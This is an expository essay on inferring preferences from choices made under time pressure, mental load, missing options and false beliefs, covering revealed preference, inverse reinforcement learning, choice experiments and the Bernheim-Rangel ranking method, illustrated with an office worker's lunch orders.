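# Inferring What People Prefer from Choices Made Under Constraint

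## What choices can and cannot show about preferences

A preference is a ranking of outcomes by how much a person wants them. Nobody can observe this ranking, so economists, and more recently designers of AI systems, infer it from what people do. In economics, a revealed preference is one inferred from choices, and a stated preference is one inferred from a person's answers to questions.

Inferring preferences from choices works well in easy cases. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a ten-year-old who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. The child presumably knows both flavours, and very little besides preference affects the choice. Many choices are harder to interpret. People choose in a hurry, while distracted, from a list someone else drew up, or because of a false belief. Their choices then reflect these circumstances as well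 as their preferences, and sometimes mostly the circumstances.

The word "preference" is also ambiguous. A person has a momentary ranking of the options when they choose. They might have a different, informed ranking if they knew the relevant facts, and yet another, reflective ranking after thinking the matter over.

### Revealed preference and what it assumes

The economist Paul Samuelson began the theory of revealed preference in 1938. Economists had long explained demand by utility, which they understood as a kind of satisfaction but could not measure. Samuelson complained that even theories that had officially abandoned utility still showed traces of it, and he set out to rebuild consumer theory from observable purchases alone.

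The basic inference is that if Mimi takes x when y was also available, Mimi ranks x at least as high as y. Hausman (2023), in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, states the corresponding consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference: if Mimi chooses x from a set that also contains y, then Mimi never chooses only y from any set that contains both. If a person's choices obey the axiom across all the sets they might face, a theorem guarantees that some ranking reproduces every one of those choices and is both complete (it covers every pair of options) and transitive (if x is above y and y above z, then x is above z). The same reasoning applies to shopping, where prices and income determine which baskets of goods the shopper could have had. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved a version for real data: if a finite record of purchases passes a related consistency test, then some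 utility function exists that every purchase in the record maximises within its budget.

The theorems show that the person acts as if following a ranking. To treat that ranking as what the person wants, an observer has to assume a good deal more:

- The person knew which options were available.
- The person had correct beliefs about what each option was and what it would lead to.
- The person had enough time to compare them. The standard model leaves deliberation out altogether and supposes that the ranking is ready before the choice begins.
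- The ranking stayed the same from one choice to the next, and did not depend on how somebody presented the options.

Hausman argues that choices are evidence about preferences only together with premises about what the person believed. At the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, for example, Romeo takes poison because he falsely believes Juliet is dead. Eloping with her is still possible, so the simple rule that people prefer what they choose over the available alternatives implies that he prefers death to eloping, which he obviously does not.

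Some economists would reply that they use "preference" to mean only the pattern of choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the behaviourist reading and contrasts it with a mentalist reading, on which preferences are states of mind and choices are actions. A behaviourist can accept the odd verdict on Romeo because it follows from the definition. But anyone who wants to help Romeo, or to build a system that would, needs the mentalist sense, so "preference" has that sense from here on.

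Inconsistent choices also don't prove that a person lacks a preference. In a case from the same encyclopedia, a guest chooses to stay at a friend's house for tea instead of going home. On the next visit the friend offers tea or cocaine, and the guest leaves in a hurry. This breaks the weak axiom, because the guest chose tea over going home the first time and going home over tea the second, though both options were available each time. Yet the guest may still know exactly what they want, since they learned something about the friend from the offer of cocaine.

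### Inverse reinforcement learning

Computer scientists came to the same problem from robotics. In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores how desirable each situation or action is, and a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The rule is easy to write for chess (one for a win, minus one for a loss, zero for a draw) but much harder for driving a car or cleaning a table. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward function from the behaviour of a person, called the demonstrator, so that the scores represent how much that person wants each thing.

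*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the problem its standard form, which has four main parts. The machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans illustrate them with a car. The states are the car's possible positions and orientations. The actions are the control signals to the steering wheel, brake and so on. A transition function gives the probability of each next state after each action. The policy is the driver's rule for choosing an action in each state. The observer usually sees only samples of the policy, as a record of states and the actions the driver took in them. The task is to find a reward function for which that policy is the best possible one.

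A system could copy the policy without learning a reward function, which is called imitation learning. Ng and Russell preferred to learn the reward because they regarded it as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). If a bridge on a commuter's route closes, the turns a system has copied from the commuter still lead to the bridge, but a system that has learned how the commuter trades time against distance and hills can work out a new route. A system that copies also repeats the demonstrator's mistakes, whereas one with the right reward function can in principle do better than the demonstrator.

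Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published use of the method. Researchers working with Google Maps data used a model with 360 million parameters to estimate route preferences from 110 million trips, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Economists also infer preferences to predict how people would respond to a new policy. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, but the tax had varied too little for past data to show what a lower one would do. A team of economists therefore estimated car buyers' preferences and simulated their behaviour under tax rates that the country had never tried.

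Ng and Russell had already noticed that a great many reward functions fit the same policy, a problem they called degeneracy. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes every policy equally good. They proposed choosing, among the rewards that fit, one that most sharply distinguishes the observed policy from the alternatives. This reduces the number of candidate rewards but still assumes that the demonstrator acted optimally, and Ng and Russell named suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for later work.

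### Behaviour as the output of a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write the problem in a form that makes room for imperfect people. Between what a person wants and what the person does they place a planner, the process that turns a reward function into behaviour, with all its limits and biases:

behaviour = planner(reward), or in symbols π = p(R)

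Here π is the policy, p the planner and R the reward function. The observer sees all or part of π but neither p nor R, so there is one equation with two unknowns. A chess player who gives away the queen may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that an observer cannot decide between such explanations, however much behaviour they see, without assuming something about the planner or the reward.

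Every method of inferring preferences therefore assumes a planner, explicitly or implicitly. Revealed preference theory assumes a perfect planner, which takes the top-ranked option available. Early IRL makes the same assumption for sequences of actions.

### The Boltzmann choice rule

Real people do not always take the option they rank highest, and a perfect planner cannot account for a single lapse. The usual repair is the Boltzmann choice rule, also known as softmax or, in economics, as the logit model. Under this rule a person chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of beta times its value:

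P(option) = e^(β × value of the option) ÷ the sum of the same term over all options

Beta, the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the person chooses the better option. When beta is zero, the person chooses at random, and as beta grows without limit, their chance of choosing the best option approaches certainty.

Suppose tea is worth 2 to someone and coffee is worth 1. With beta at 1, the term for tea is e² ≈ 7.39 and the term for coffee is e¹ ≈ 2.72, so the chance that they choose tea is 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73 percent. With beta at 3 the chance rises to about 95 percent, and with beta at 0 it is 50 percent.

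An observer has to infer values from choices. If someone chooses tea 73 percent of the time, the difference in value between tea and the other option, multiplied by beta, is about 1. The difference could be 1 with a beta of 1, or 10 with a beta of 0.1. The observer can infer only the product, and so can't tell whether the person has a strong preference and chooses carelessly or has a weak one and chooses carefully.

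The randomness also has more than one interpretation. In much of the IRL literature, it represents the demonstrator's errors. Rawat and Rust show that economists reach the same formula by assuming the person chooses perfectly but responds to things the observer cannot see, such as a sore throat on the day of the tea.

The rule has a firmer limit. Whenever beta is above zero, the better option is more likely to be chosen, so the rule allows for occasional lapses but not for a lasting tendency to choose the worse option. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit and regretting each cigarette. A model that treats departures from the best choice as random noise will predict very well that this person will smoke tomorrow, but it will do so by assigning a higher value to smoking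 than to not smoking.

### Five kinds of constraint

The circumstances that keep people from choosing what they prefer fall roughly into five kinds: lack of time, mental load, missing options, false beliefs and limited skill. These kinds overlap, and several can affect one choice at once.

A person who is short of time may compare only a few of the options. The choice then shows a preference only among the options the person compared. Hausman credits Herbert Simon with the argument that it can be rational to use strategies that reduce deliberation, even though they will sometimes lead to an option that turns out worse than another.

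Mental load, or cognitive load, is demand on working memory from something other than the choice, such as holding a number in mind. It leaves less capacity for weighing the options, so habits and whatever stands out on the page may influence the choice more. A complicated choice probably strains the same capacity. Beshears and colleagues report that participation in American workplace savings plans falls by 1.5 to 2 percentage points for every ten extra funds on the menu. At two firms that offered non-participants a single ready-made contribution rate and investment mix, participation rose by 10 to 22 percentage points, even though every earlier option remained available. The ready-made offer seems unlikely to have changed how much those workers wanted a pension.

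When options are missing, an observer can misread preferences by being wrong about the choice set, the options the person actually had. For example, a shopper who prefers bread may take a banana because the shop has run out of bread. An observer who thinks bread was available will conclude that the shopper prefers bananas. Steinhardt and Evans point out that, more generally, if an observer wrongly assumes people could take an action, those people will seem to place a high value on not taking it.

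False beliefs can also mislead an observer. If someone walks to a cafe without knowing it has closed, an observer who assumes they knew will infer that they like walking. In surveys, American workers on average rated their own employer's stock as less risky than a diversified fund, so a worker who puts all their retirement savings into that stock may misunderstand the risk rather than want it. Beshears and colleagues note that low saving is just as hard to interpret. A household may care little about the future, or it may care a great deal but underestimate what health care will cost.

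Limited skill covers failures of memory, calculation, foresight and self-control in people who have the time and the facts. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a program that infers goals from keystrokes. If a user keeps forgetting and resetting the same passwords, the program might infer that the user enjoys resetting them. Practice corrects some of these failures, but only when feedback comes quickly. People learn from late fees to pay their credit card bills on time, but middle-aged workers get almost no feedback on whether they are saving enough for retirement.

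In the equation, lack of time, mental load and limited skill all change the planner. Missing options and false beliefs can mislead the observer even when the planner is perfect, because the person is solving a different problem from the one the observer assumes.

### The two-minute lunch

An office worker has two minutes to order lunch and takes the first meal listed, A, three days in a row. Meal B was also on the list. Does the worker prefer A to B?

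The simple rule of revealed preference gives a quick yes, and the choices are perfectly consistent. But somebody who always takes the top item on a list that never changes its order will pass any consistency test, whatever they like to eat. Several explanations fit the three lunches:

- The worker prefers A, and would order it with an hour to spare.
- The worker likes both about equally, and the first will do.
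- The two minutes ran out, or felt as if they would, before the worker had read as far as B.
- The worker was thinking about the next meeting and repeated yesterday's order out of habit.
- B had sold out by the time the worker ordered.
- The worker wrongly believed that B contained something they cannot eat, or took the top of the list for a recommendation.
- The worker is poor at predicting which meal will still seem a good idea at three o'clock.
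- The worker prefers B, but not by enough to spend scarce minutes looking for it.

Pension enrolment gives some idea of how strongly an easy option can influence people. Beshears and colleagues describe four companies that changed whether new employees joined the savings plan by default. When employees had to sign up, between 25 and 43 percent had joined six months after being hired. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, the figure was between 86 and 96 percent. These figures make position on the menu a serious possible explanation for the lunches, but they do not show that it is the right one, because the top of a menu is a weaker nudge than a default, since the worker still has to order A.

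The second and third days provide less evidence than they might seem to. Three orders of A would be three pieces of evidence if the worker chose afresh each day. But if the list was arranged the same way and the worker again had two minutes, whatever led to the first order may also have led to the later ones.

What the choice shows also depends on which ranking the question is about. When ordering, the worker may have wanted A because it was there and time was short, but might rank B higher knowing what was in both meals. The first ranking is probably enough for a caterer deciding how much of A to cook tomorrow, but an assistant that orders on the worker's behalf, with no shortage of time, needs the second.

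## Testing whether time pressure or mental load changed the choices

The two-minute lunch example doesn't show whether haste affected the worker's three orders. The direct way to find out is to compare the same person's choices with and without time pressure. Psychologists and economists have made many such comparisons, mostly in laboratories and often with gambles, whose payoffs and odds an experimenter can set exactly.

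Pressure can change choices in three ways:

- It can add noise. The person ranks the options as before but slips more often, so choice consistency falls.
- It can shift the preference that the choices express. A hurried person may become keener on a sure thing, for example.
- It can switch the person to a simpler strategy, such as taking whichever gamble has the biggest prize and ignoring the odds.

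An observer needs to know which of these happened because the remedies differ. More data will average out noise, but if hurrying shifted people's rankings, more data from hurried people will only measure the shifted rankings more exactly. If someone looked only at the prizes, their choices contain no information about how they feel about the odds.

### Why choice shares cannot separate the explanations

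Suppose people choose the riskier of two gambles 37 percent of the time without time pressure and 44 percent with it. Time pressure could be making them more willing to take risks, or it could be making their choices more random. Someone choosing at random would take the riskier gamble half the time, so added randomness would also move the rate from 37 percent towards 50.

The probit model, a close relative of the Boltzmann choice rule, makes this exact. It supposes that a random error, drawn from a bell curve, disturbs each comparison:

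P(risky) = Φ((U(risky) − U(safe)) ÷ noise)

U is the value of a gamble to the person, the noise parameter is the standard deviation of the error, and Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given number. A larger noise parameter means the person picks the better option less reliably, which is the opposite of the effect of a larger beta.

Suppose the risky gamble is worth 0.05 less to someone than the safe one. With noise at 0.15, they choose the risky gamble Φ(−0.05 ÷ 0.15) = Φ(−0.33), or about 37 percent, of the time. With noise at 0.32, the share rises to Φ(−0.05 ÷ 0.32) = Φ(−0.16), or about 44 percent, even though their preference is the same.

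A real shift could produce the same 44 percent. The formula also gives 44 if noise stays at 0.15 and hurry makes the risky gamble more appealing by 0.027. The overall share is 44 percent again if 11 percent of people change strategy and start taking the gamble with the biggest prize, which is always the risky one, while everyone else chooses as before.

Other pairs of gambles distinguish between the explanations. The table shows the same three changes applied to a pair in which the risky gamble is slightly better and a pair in which it is much worse, assuming that the shift adds 0.027 each time.

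| Value of risky gamble minus value of safe one | No pressure | More noise | Shift towards risk | 11% take the biggest prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 37% | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| +0.05 | 63% | 56% | 70% | 67% |
| −0.50 | under 1% | 6% | under 1% | 11% |

When the risky gamble is the better one, noise makes people choose it less often, while a shift toward risk-taking or the biggest-prize rule makes them choose it more often. The very bad gamble helps to distinguish the shift from the rule, because a slightly bolder person still refuses it but a person who looks only at prizes accepts it.

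A range of gambles also lets an observer separate beta, the noise parameter, from the difference in value, because money provides a unit for measuring value. If the model fixes the value of one extra franc of expected payoff (the average payoff over many plays), the estimate of beta depends on how sharply choices respond to extra francs, and the estimate of risk preference depends on how many extra francs it takes before the person chooses the risky gamble half the time. The fixed unit is still an assumption, since someone who cared less about money when hurried would look noisier.

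### Two seconds to choose a gamble

In *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*, Olschewski and Rieskamp (2021) tested all three explanations on the same data. In their first experiment, 43 current and former students of the University of Basel saw 120 pairs of gambles twice, once with 30 seconds to choose and once with 2 seconds. In a pretest, people had needed about 1.8 seconds just to say which of two fixed sums was larger, so 2 seconds left little time for weighing odds. The experimenters paid out one randomly drawn choice, which earned nothing if the participant had missed the deadline.

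Participants took the riskier gamble 36 percent of the time when they had 30 seconds to choose and 40 percent when they had 2 seconds. Olschewski and Rieskamp fitted a probit model in which a gamble's value is its expected payoff plus a risk parameter times the spread of its payoffs, so a negative parameter means a dislike of risk. Under time pressure, the noise parameter rose from 0.15 to 0.32, but there was no clear change in the risk parameter. It averaged −0.39, and the estimated effect of pressure on it was 0.01, with a 95 percent interval from −0.06 to 0.09. Two other error models, including the logit, led to the same conclusion.

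The model could also classify participants as users of simple rules, which compare one payoff from each gamble at a time and stop at the first clear difference. The probability that a participant used such a rule rose from 4 percent to 23 percent under pressure. But the best-fitting rule starts with the worst payoff in each gamble, which usually favours the safer gamble, so a switch to it would do little to explain why people took more risks. Choices also became noisier among participants who kept weighing all the information.

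The second experiment used 60 psychology students and more complicated gambles, with up to four possible payoffs. Each student's time limit was set so that only the fastest quarter of their own practice choices would have met it, and the limits averaged 4.12 seconds. Under the time limit, risky choices rose from 34 to 38 percent and noise rose from 0.26 to 0.36, but the risk parameter again did not change reliably. The probability of using a simple rule rose from 21 to 38 percent, although the interval for that change just included zero.

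This experiment also included pairs in which one gamble was plainly better because it gave at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more. When the worse gamble was the riskier one, participants chose it 3.33 percent of the time without time pressure and 9.70 percent with it. When the worse gamble was the safer one, they chose it 16.79 percent of the time without pressure and 22.49 percent with it. A greater taste for risk under pressure could explain the first increase but not the second, since it would have led participants to choose the worse gamble less often when it was safer. Hurried participants were also less likely than unhurried ones to take risky gambles with a much higher expected payoff, as we would expect if time pressure made choices noisier.

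### Cases where haste did more than add noise

Estimating noise separately does not always remove the shift. *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking* (Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments with about 1,700 people in Sweden, the United States and Austria. Participants chose between a sure amount and an even chance of a larger one, for both gains and losses. Some had to answer within 7 seconds, while others had to wait 7 or 20 seconds before answering. The hurried group gambled less over gains (61 percent against 67) and more over losses (53 percent against 46).

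The loss figure crosses 50 percent. Noise cannot push the share of one person's choices on one question across 50 percent, but it can push an average over many people and questions across it, so the comparison still needs a model. In the model that Kirchler and colleagues fitted, the hurried group had more noise than the waiting group. Its risk parameter, which is 1 when risk as such makes no difference to the person, was also further from 1, at 0.89 against 0.92 for gains and 0.77 against 0.85 for losses.

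These results conflict less with the Basel experiments than they seem to. The comparison group in Basel had plenty of time, whereas here it had to wait. One of the Austrian experiments also included a group with no time rule. For losses, the risk parameter was 0.81 in both that group and the hurried group, and 0.88 in the group that had to wait. So the enforced wait, rather than the hurry, probably changed the choices about losses. The evidence on gains is weaker, because once the model allowed for noise, only one of the four experiments showed a significant difference between hurrying and waiting. The model also used one risk parameter for everyone in a group, whereas Olschewski and Rieskamp estimated one for each person, so some real differences between people may have been counted as noise.

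Time pressure can also make people's choices differ more. In *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, Chen and Krajbich (2018) gave 102 people 200 choices each about dividing money with a stranger. In one, the chooser could take 95 and leave the other person 18, or take 85 and leave 21. Participants had 2 seconds for 50 of the choices, had to look at the options for 10 seconds before answering another 50, and had unlimited time for the rest. Under the 2-second limit, people who were selfish with unlimited time became more selfish and generous people became more generous, whereas random errors would have moved both groups closer to choosing each option half the time.

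Chen and Krajbich explain this with a version of the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold. They propose that people start each choice leaning towards what they usually pick, and that this lean has more influence when there is less time to gather evidence. They estimated each person's lean from the choices without a time limit, and it predicted fairly well which way that person's hurried and delayed choices would differ. A model with a lean also fitted better than one without for 71 of the 102 people.

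An average can hide these effects. Time pressure made 56 participants more selfish and 46 more generous than they were in the delayed choices, so a researcher who looked only at the group might have found almost no effect. The same could be true of the risk parameter in Basel, where individual changes also went in both directions. When someone who leans strongly toward one option chooses in a hurry, the choice is mainly evidence of what they usually prefer, and poor evidence of whether another option would have suited them better on that occasion.

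Framing provides another test. People tend to gamble more when experimenters describe the same sure amount as a loss rather than a gain. Noise would normally narrow this gap, because it moves the share of people who gamble towards 50 percent under both descriptions. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, found that a 1-second limit widened it. In one of their problems, a participant who started with 60 yuan could gamble or accept a sure result worded as "keep 15 yuan" or "lose 45 yuan". However, the first experiment had only 26 usable participants, the stakes were hypothetical, and the widening was not statistically significant in a second experiment.

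Time pressure can weaken a bias. People often choose option A more when a third option is added that is plainly worse than A but not plainly worse than B. They also often choose an option more when it becomes the middle one of three. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* describes an experiment by Pettibone in which people had 2, 4, 6 or 8 seconds to look at three options. Both effects were smaller when people had less time, perhaps because the effects depend on comparisons that people in a hurry don't have time to make.

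Gong and colleagues summarise a 2023 meta-analysis by Belli and others, covering four decades of research, which found that the effect of time pressure on risk-taking varied a great deal with the task and the framing of the outcomes. Researchers agree more about how people cope. According to Spiliopoulos and Ortmann (2017), in *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, people under pressure take in less information, do so faster, and compare the options on a few selected features. If so, the direction of any shift will depend on which features people notice first, and an observer can't apply a correction estimated on gambles to choices about lunch. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann also cite evidence that people change their behaviour when they merely believe they are short of time.

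### People who miss the deadline

The result of a time-pressure experiment also depends on what the researchers do with people who run out of time. In *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects*, Kocher, Schindler and colleagues (2018) had 379 people in Munich choose between gambles with and without a tight time limit. The limit applied to each block of 12 choices, so participants had to ration their time. Ninety left at least one block unfinished.

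Without the tight limit, those 90 people had been slower than the rest (324 seconds in total against 221) and had chosen better, with an average expected payoff of −1.06 euros against −1.21. They were also less likely to choose a gamble because it contained a conspicuous gain (47 percent of the time against 61 percent). Under pressure they began just as carefully and still chose better than the others on the early items that everyone answered, but they ran out of time before finishing.

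A researcher who drops everyone who missed a deadline therefore loses many of the most careful choosers. If a separate, unhurried group keeps them, the difference between the groups will look like an effect of haste. Counting each missed choice as the worst possible outcome creates the opposite problem, because it makes careful people look like worse decision-makers than the others. By that measure, the 90 scored −2.29 euros and the rest scored −1.22. Kocher and colleagues note that some well-known experiments on whether haste makes people more cooperative excluded about half of their participants for missing the deadline, and that other researchers have blamed this for failed replications. Missed answers were much rarer in the experiments by Kirchler and colleagues, between 2.5 and 6.2 percent of hurried choices.

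The way a task is scored can cause a similar problem. In *Can anticipated regret promote rationality?* (2025), participants inflated a simulated balloon that might burst, and the number of pumps measured how much risk they would take. In the hurried condition, taking more than 3 seconds over a pump ended the round. Participants who had not been prompted to think about regret averaged 5.74 pumps under time pressure and 7.90 without it. Some of this difference may reflect caution, but some may come from rounds that ended early because a participant was too slow.

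### Holding a number in mind

In experiments on mental load, people usually have to remember a number while they choose. Deck and Jahedi (2015), in *The Effect of Cognitive Load on Economic Decision Making*, compared one-digit numbers with eight-digit ones. With eight digits to remember, participants did worse at arithmetic, avoided risk more and became more impatient over money. Much of the effect came from the people whose arithmetic worsened most.

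In *The effect of cognitive load on economic decision-making*, Ball, Katz and colleagues (2022) used the original software to repeat the first of Deck and Jahedi's two experiments. They registered their predictions in advance and reported results for 198 participants at Virginia Tech. The table gives the effect of the longer number in each study, in percentage points.

| Effect of remembering eight digits instead of one | Deck and Jahedi, first experiment | Ball and colleagues |
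|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in arithmetic | −12.2 | −6.9 |
| Choices of the risky option | −5.4 | −0.5 |
| Choices of the earlier, smaller payment | −4.1 | −0.7 |

Only the effect on arithmetic replicated. The longer number clearly added mental load, but it did not detectably change how people chose between gambles or between payment dates. Even among the participants whose arithmetic worsened most, the data on gambles were nearly ten times as likely if load had no effect as if the original effect was real. The finding on patience was already inconsistent. In the experiment shown in the table, load made people more patient in hypothetical choices about waiting, but the effect reversed in Deck and Jahedi's second experiment.

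The replication is better evidence that mental load didn't shift preferences than that it didn't make choices noisier. With one digit to remember, participants in both studies took the risky option 53 percent of the time, and extra noise can hardly move an average that close to 50. The payment choices are more informative about noise, because people took the earlier payment only about 32 percent of the time. Random slips should have raised that figure toward 50, but in the replication it didn't change. Olschewski and Rieskamp report that their earlier study with Scheibehenne estimated noise and preference together for people under load. It found that load made choices about waiting for money and about sharing it less consistent but barely changed the preferences.

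Drichoutis and Nayga (2017), in *Economic rationality under cognitive load*, tested consistency more directly. They had 178 students in Athens divide points between two accounts 60 times, at changing exchange rates. The students knew that only one account would pay and that each was equally likely to do so. The researchers then checked whether a single ranking could explain each student's choices, using the kind of test that Afriat devised for purchases. The 60 rounds made the test hard to pass by luck. In a simulation of 50,000 people choosing at random, 66 percent reached the usual pass mark after 10 rounds, but only 2 people did after 60.

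Remembering eight digits made the students worse at reasoning tasks but had no detectable effect on how consistent their choices were, how often they chose plainly worse allocations, or their attitude to risk. They may have made up for the load by taking longer, since nothing forced them to choose quickly. They may also have given the number less attention. They recalled all eight digits only 37 percent of the time after an allocation, although across all the tasks they got at least four digits right 73 percent of the time. The consistency test also cannot rule out every simple strategy, since a student who always split the points equally would pass it perfectly.

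Mental load and time pressure therefore affect choices differently. Drichoutis and Nayga cite a comparison of four ways to impose mental load, in which remembering numbers and recalling sounds worked more reliably than time pressure. An observer who knows that a person was distracted but had plenty of time should assume that the choices were impaired less than the 2-second experiments suggest.

### A procedure for checking

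These experiments suggest a way of checking whether pressure affected a given set of choices:

1. Give the same people the same items with and without the pressure. Allow ample time in the unhurried condition, but do not force anyone to wait. Vary which condition comes first, because people change with practice and fatigue. In the second Basel experiment, the typical unhurried choice took 5.1 seconds in the early blocks and 3.7 in the last ones.
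2. Use items that range from close calls to easy decisions, and make sure that each kind of option is sometimes the better one. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann also recommend varying the difficulty of the task together with the degree of pressure, which helps to show how people are deciding.
3. Include items with one plainly better option. In some of them the better option should be the one that a shift would favour, and in others the one that it would count against.
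4. Record every missed deadline and what the same person chose on that item without pressure. Suppose hurried people took the risky option in 40 percent of the choices they completed but missed 10 percent of their deadlines. The share over all items could then be anything from 36 to 46 percent, and that range is wide enough to hide the whole effect in Basel.
5. Fit noise and preference together, and let both differ between the two conditions. Compare the result with models in which only one of them changes and with models of simple rules. Then look at individuals as well as the average.

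An observer often has only a record of past behaviour and cannot set deadlines. The nearest substitute is to compare the same person's busy and quiet days. This is better than comparing busy people with unhurried ones because, as Kocher and colleagues point out, people choose jobs and activities partly by how well they cope with pressure. Busy and quiet days may still differ in other ways, since a person may also decide quickly because little is at stake.

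The office worker could be tested over several weeks of lunches, with two minutes to order on some days and twenty on others, from a menu rearranged daily. The original three orders of A in a row count somewhat against noise, which tends to scatter choices. If the worker still chooses A when given twenty minutes, wherever it is listed, haste probably did not produce those orders. If the worker tends to pick the top item when given two minutes but not when given twenty, the worker was using a simple strategy, and the hurried orders contain almost no information about preferences between A and B. If the worker orders A in two minutes and B in twenty, wherever they are listed, something about A itself appeals to the worker in a hurry, perhaps only its familiarity. The menu could also list a smaller portion of A at a higher price. If the worker sometimes orders it in two minutes but never in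 twenty, the worker is making mistakes when hurried.

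## Deciding which choices should count as evidence

Suppose the office worker orders meal A with two minutes to choose and meal B with twenty, wherever the meals are listed. These choices conflict, and dismissing the hurried ones as mistakes would assume what the worker prefers. The economist Bernheim points out in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016) that the usual definition of a mistake is circular. Economists identify mistakes by comparing choices with true preferences, but they infer true preferences from the choices that were not mistakes.

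A conflict between choices doesn't show which one is wrong. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss a well-known experiment with coffee mugs. Students who chose between a mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Others, who were given the mug first and then said at what prices they would sell it back, valued it at a median of $7.12. Both groups could go home with a mug or with money, so the difference in wording is a poor reason for doubling the price. But the data don't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

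### Momentary, informed or reflective

An observer therefore has to decide which ranking to look for before calling any choice a mistake. In another experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, workers picked a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who picked in the late afternoon, when people tend to be hungrier, chose unhealthy snacks such as Mars bars more often than those who picked after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same.

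If the observer wants momentary rankings, each set of choices is good evidence for its own time of day. If the observer wants informed rankings, it matters what the workers understood. They all knew what apples and Mars bars were like, but some may have misjudged how hungry they would be. Among workers due to get their snack late in the afternoon, those who chose after lunch were the most likely to make this error, so choosing an apple could have been the mistake. The experiment has no data on reflective rankings.

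The purpose of the inference usually determines which ranking is needed, since the choices themselves can't. This was the case for the caterer and the assistant, who both wanted to know about the worker's lunch.

### Sen's criticism of reading preference off choice

Even a calm and well-informed choice may not show what a person prefers. Sen's *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two prisoners will get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both will get shorter sentences if both stay silent than if both confess. Suppose each cares only about their own sentence but stays silent because they follow a rule against betraying a partner. An observer who equates choice with preference will wrongly conclude that each cares about the other's sentence.

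Sen later gave a more everyday example. A dinner guest takes an apple when there are two in the bowl but leaves the apple when there is only one. The guest likes apples equally in both cases but is being polite in the second.

Hédoin (2016), in *Sen’s criticism of revealed preference theory and its ‘neo-samuelsonian critique’*, sets out the reply from modern defenders that revealed preference theory never denied that people have motives, so Sen's examples don't undermine it. That is a fair defence of a theory meant to describe and predict choices. It is less useful to a host deciding whether to offer the guest the last apple, because the host needs to know why the guest left it.

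### Ranking options only where the choices agree

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) offers a way to work with conflicting choices. It describes each choice situation by the set of options and by a condition that may affect what the person chooses but should not affect how anyone evaluates the result. Typical conditions include the order of a list, the default option and the time of the decision.

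An observer can separate conditions from features of the options by imagining that somebody else makes the decision. A red car is still red when another person picks it, so colour is a feature of the option. "Chosen by me in a hurry" no longer applies when somebody else chooses, so hurry is a condition. Hunger at the time of eating is a different case. It affects how good the meal will be, so the observer should include it in the description of the outcome.

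The method then has two steps:

1. Remove the situations in which there is good reason to distrust the choice.
2. Rank x above y only if, in all the situations that remain, the person never chooses y when x is available.

When the remaining choices between two options conflict, the options stay unranked. Bernheim, for instance, considers someone who will accept anything from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on how the question is asked. If all those answers count as evidence, the observer can conclude only that the object is worth between $3 and $5 to that person.

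The ranking never contradicts a choice that the observer has kept. If the person once chose x from a set, nothing else in that set can rank above x. Bernheim and Rangel prove that, of all the rankings with this property, theirs settles the most comparisons. It also cannot contain a cycle. If a ranked above b, b above c, and c above a, the person could not choose anything from a menu of all three, because each option would have another ranked above it. But people do choose something from such a menu. The proof requires the observer to know what the person would choose from the larger menu, and a record that contains only choices from pairs can still produce a cycle.

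### A worked example

Suppose the office worker orders lunch on seven days, from menus that list the meals in the order shown.

| Day | Time to order | Menu | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 minutes | A, B, C | A |
| 2 | 2 minutes | A, B | A |
| 3 | 2 minutes | B, C | B |
| 4 | 20 minutes | A, B, C | B |
| 5 | 20 minutes | A, B | B |
| 6 | 20 minutes | A, C | A |
| 7 | 20 minutes | B, C | B |

If the observer keeps all seven days, C ranks below both A and B, because the worker never orders C when either of the others is on the menu. A and B stay unranked relative to each other, since the worker chooses each over the other on two days. An assistant could safely rule out C but would have no grounds for choosing between A and B.

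Now suppose the observer learns that, on the two-minute days, the worker read only the first line of the menu and could not say afterwards what else was on it. The observer then has a reason to drop days 1 to 3. The choices on the remaining days rank B above A and A above C. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice made in a suspect situation and contradicted by choices made in trustworthy ones. By that definition, the orders on days 1 and 2 were mistakes, but the equally careless order on day 3 was not, because the worker would have chosen B over C anyway.

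Another observer might drop days 4 to 7 instead, arguing that people with twenty minutes to think order what sounds respectable. That leaves A above B and B above C. The same record therefore supports opposite conclusions about A and B, depending on which days the observer drops.

The rule in the example depends on a person never making certain choices, but real people make mistakes. Under the Boltzmann choice rule, a person picks each option some of the time, so applying the example's rule literally to a long record would not rank any options. An observer has to first estimate what the person usually chooses under each condition, and then apply the rule to those estimates.

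Bernheim and Rangel doubt that the simpler rule of going with a person's most frequent choice is safe, because the person may choose best in a rare condition. Under that rule, a worker who chooses A on the 200 days a year when they are rushed and B on the ten when they have time would count as preferring A.

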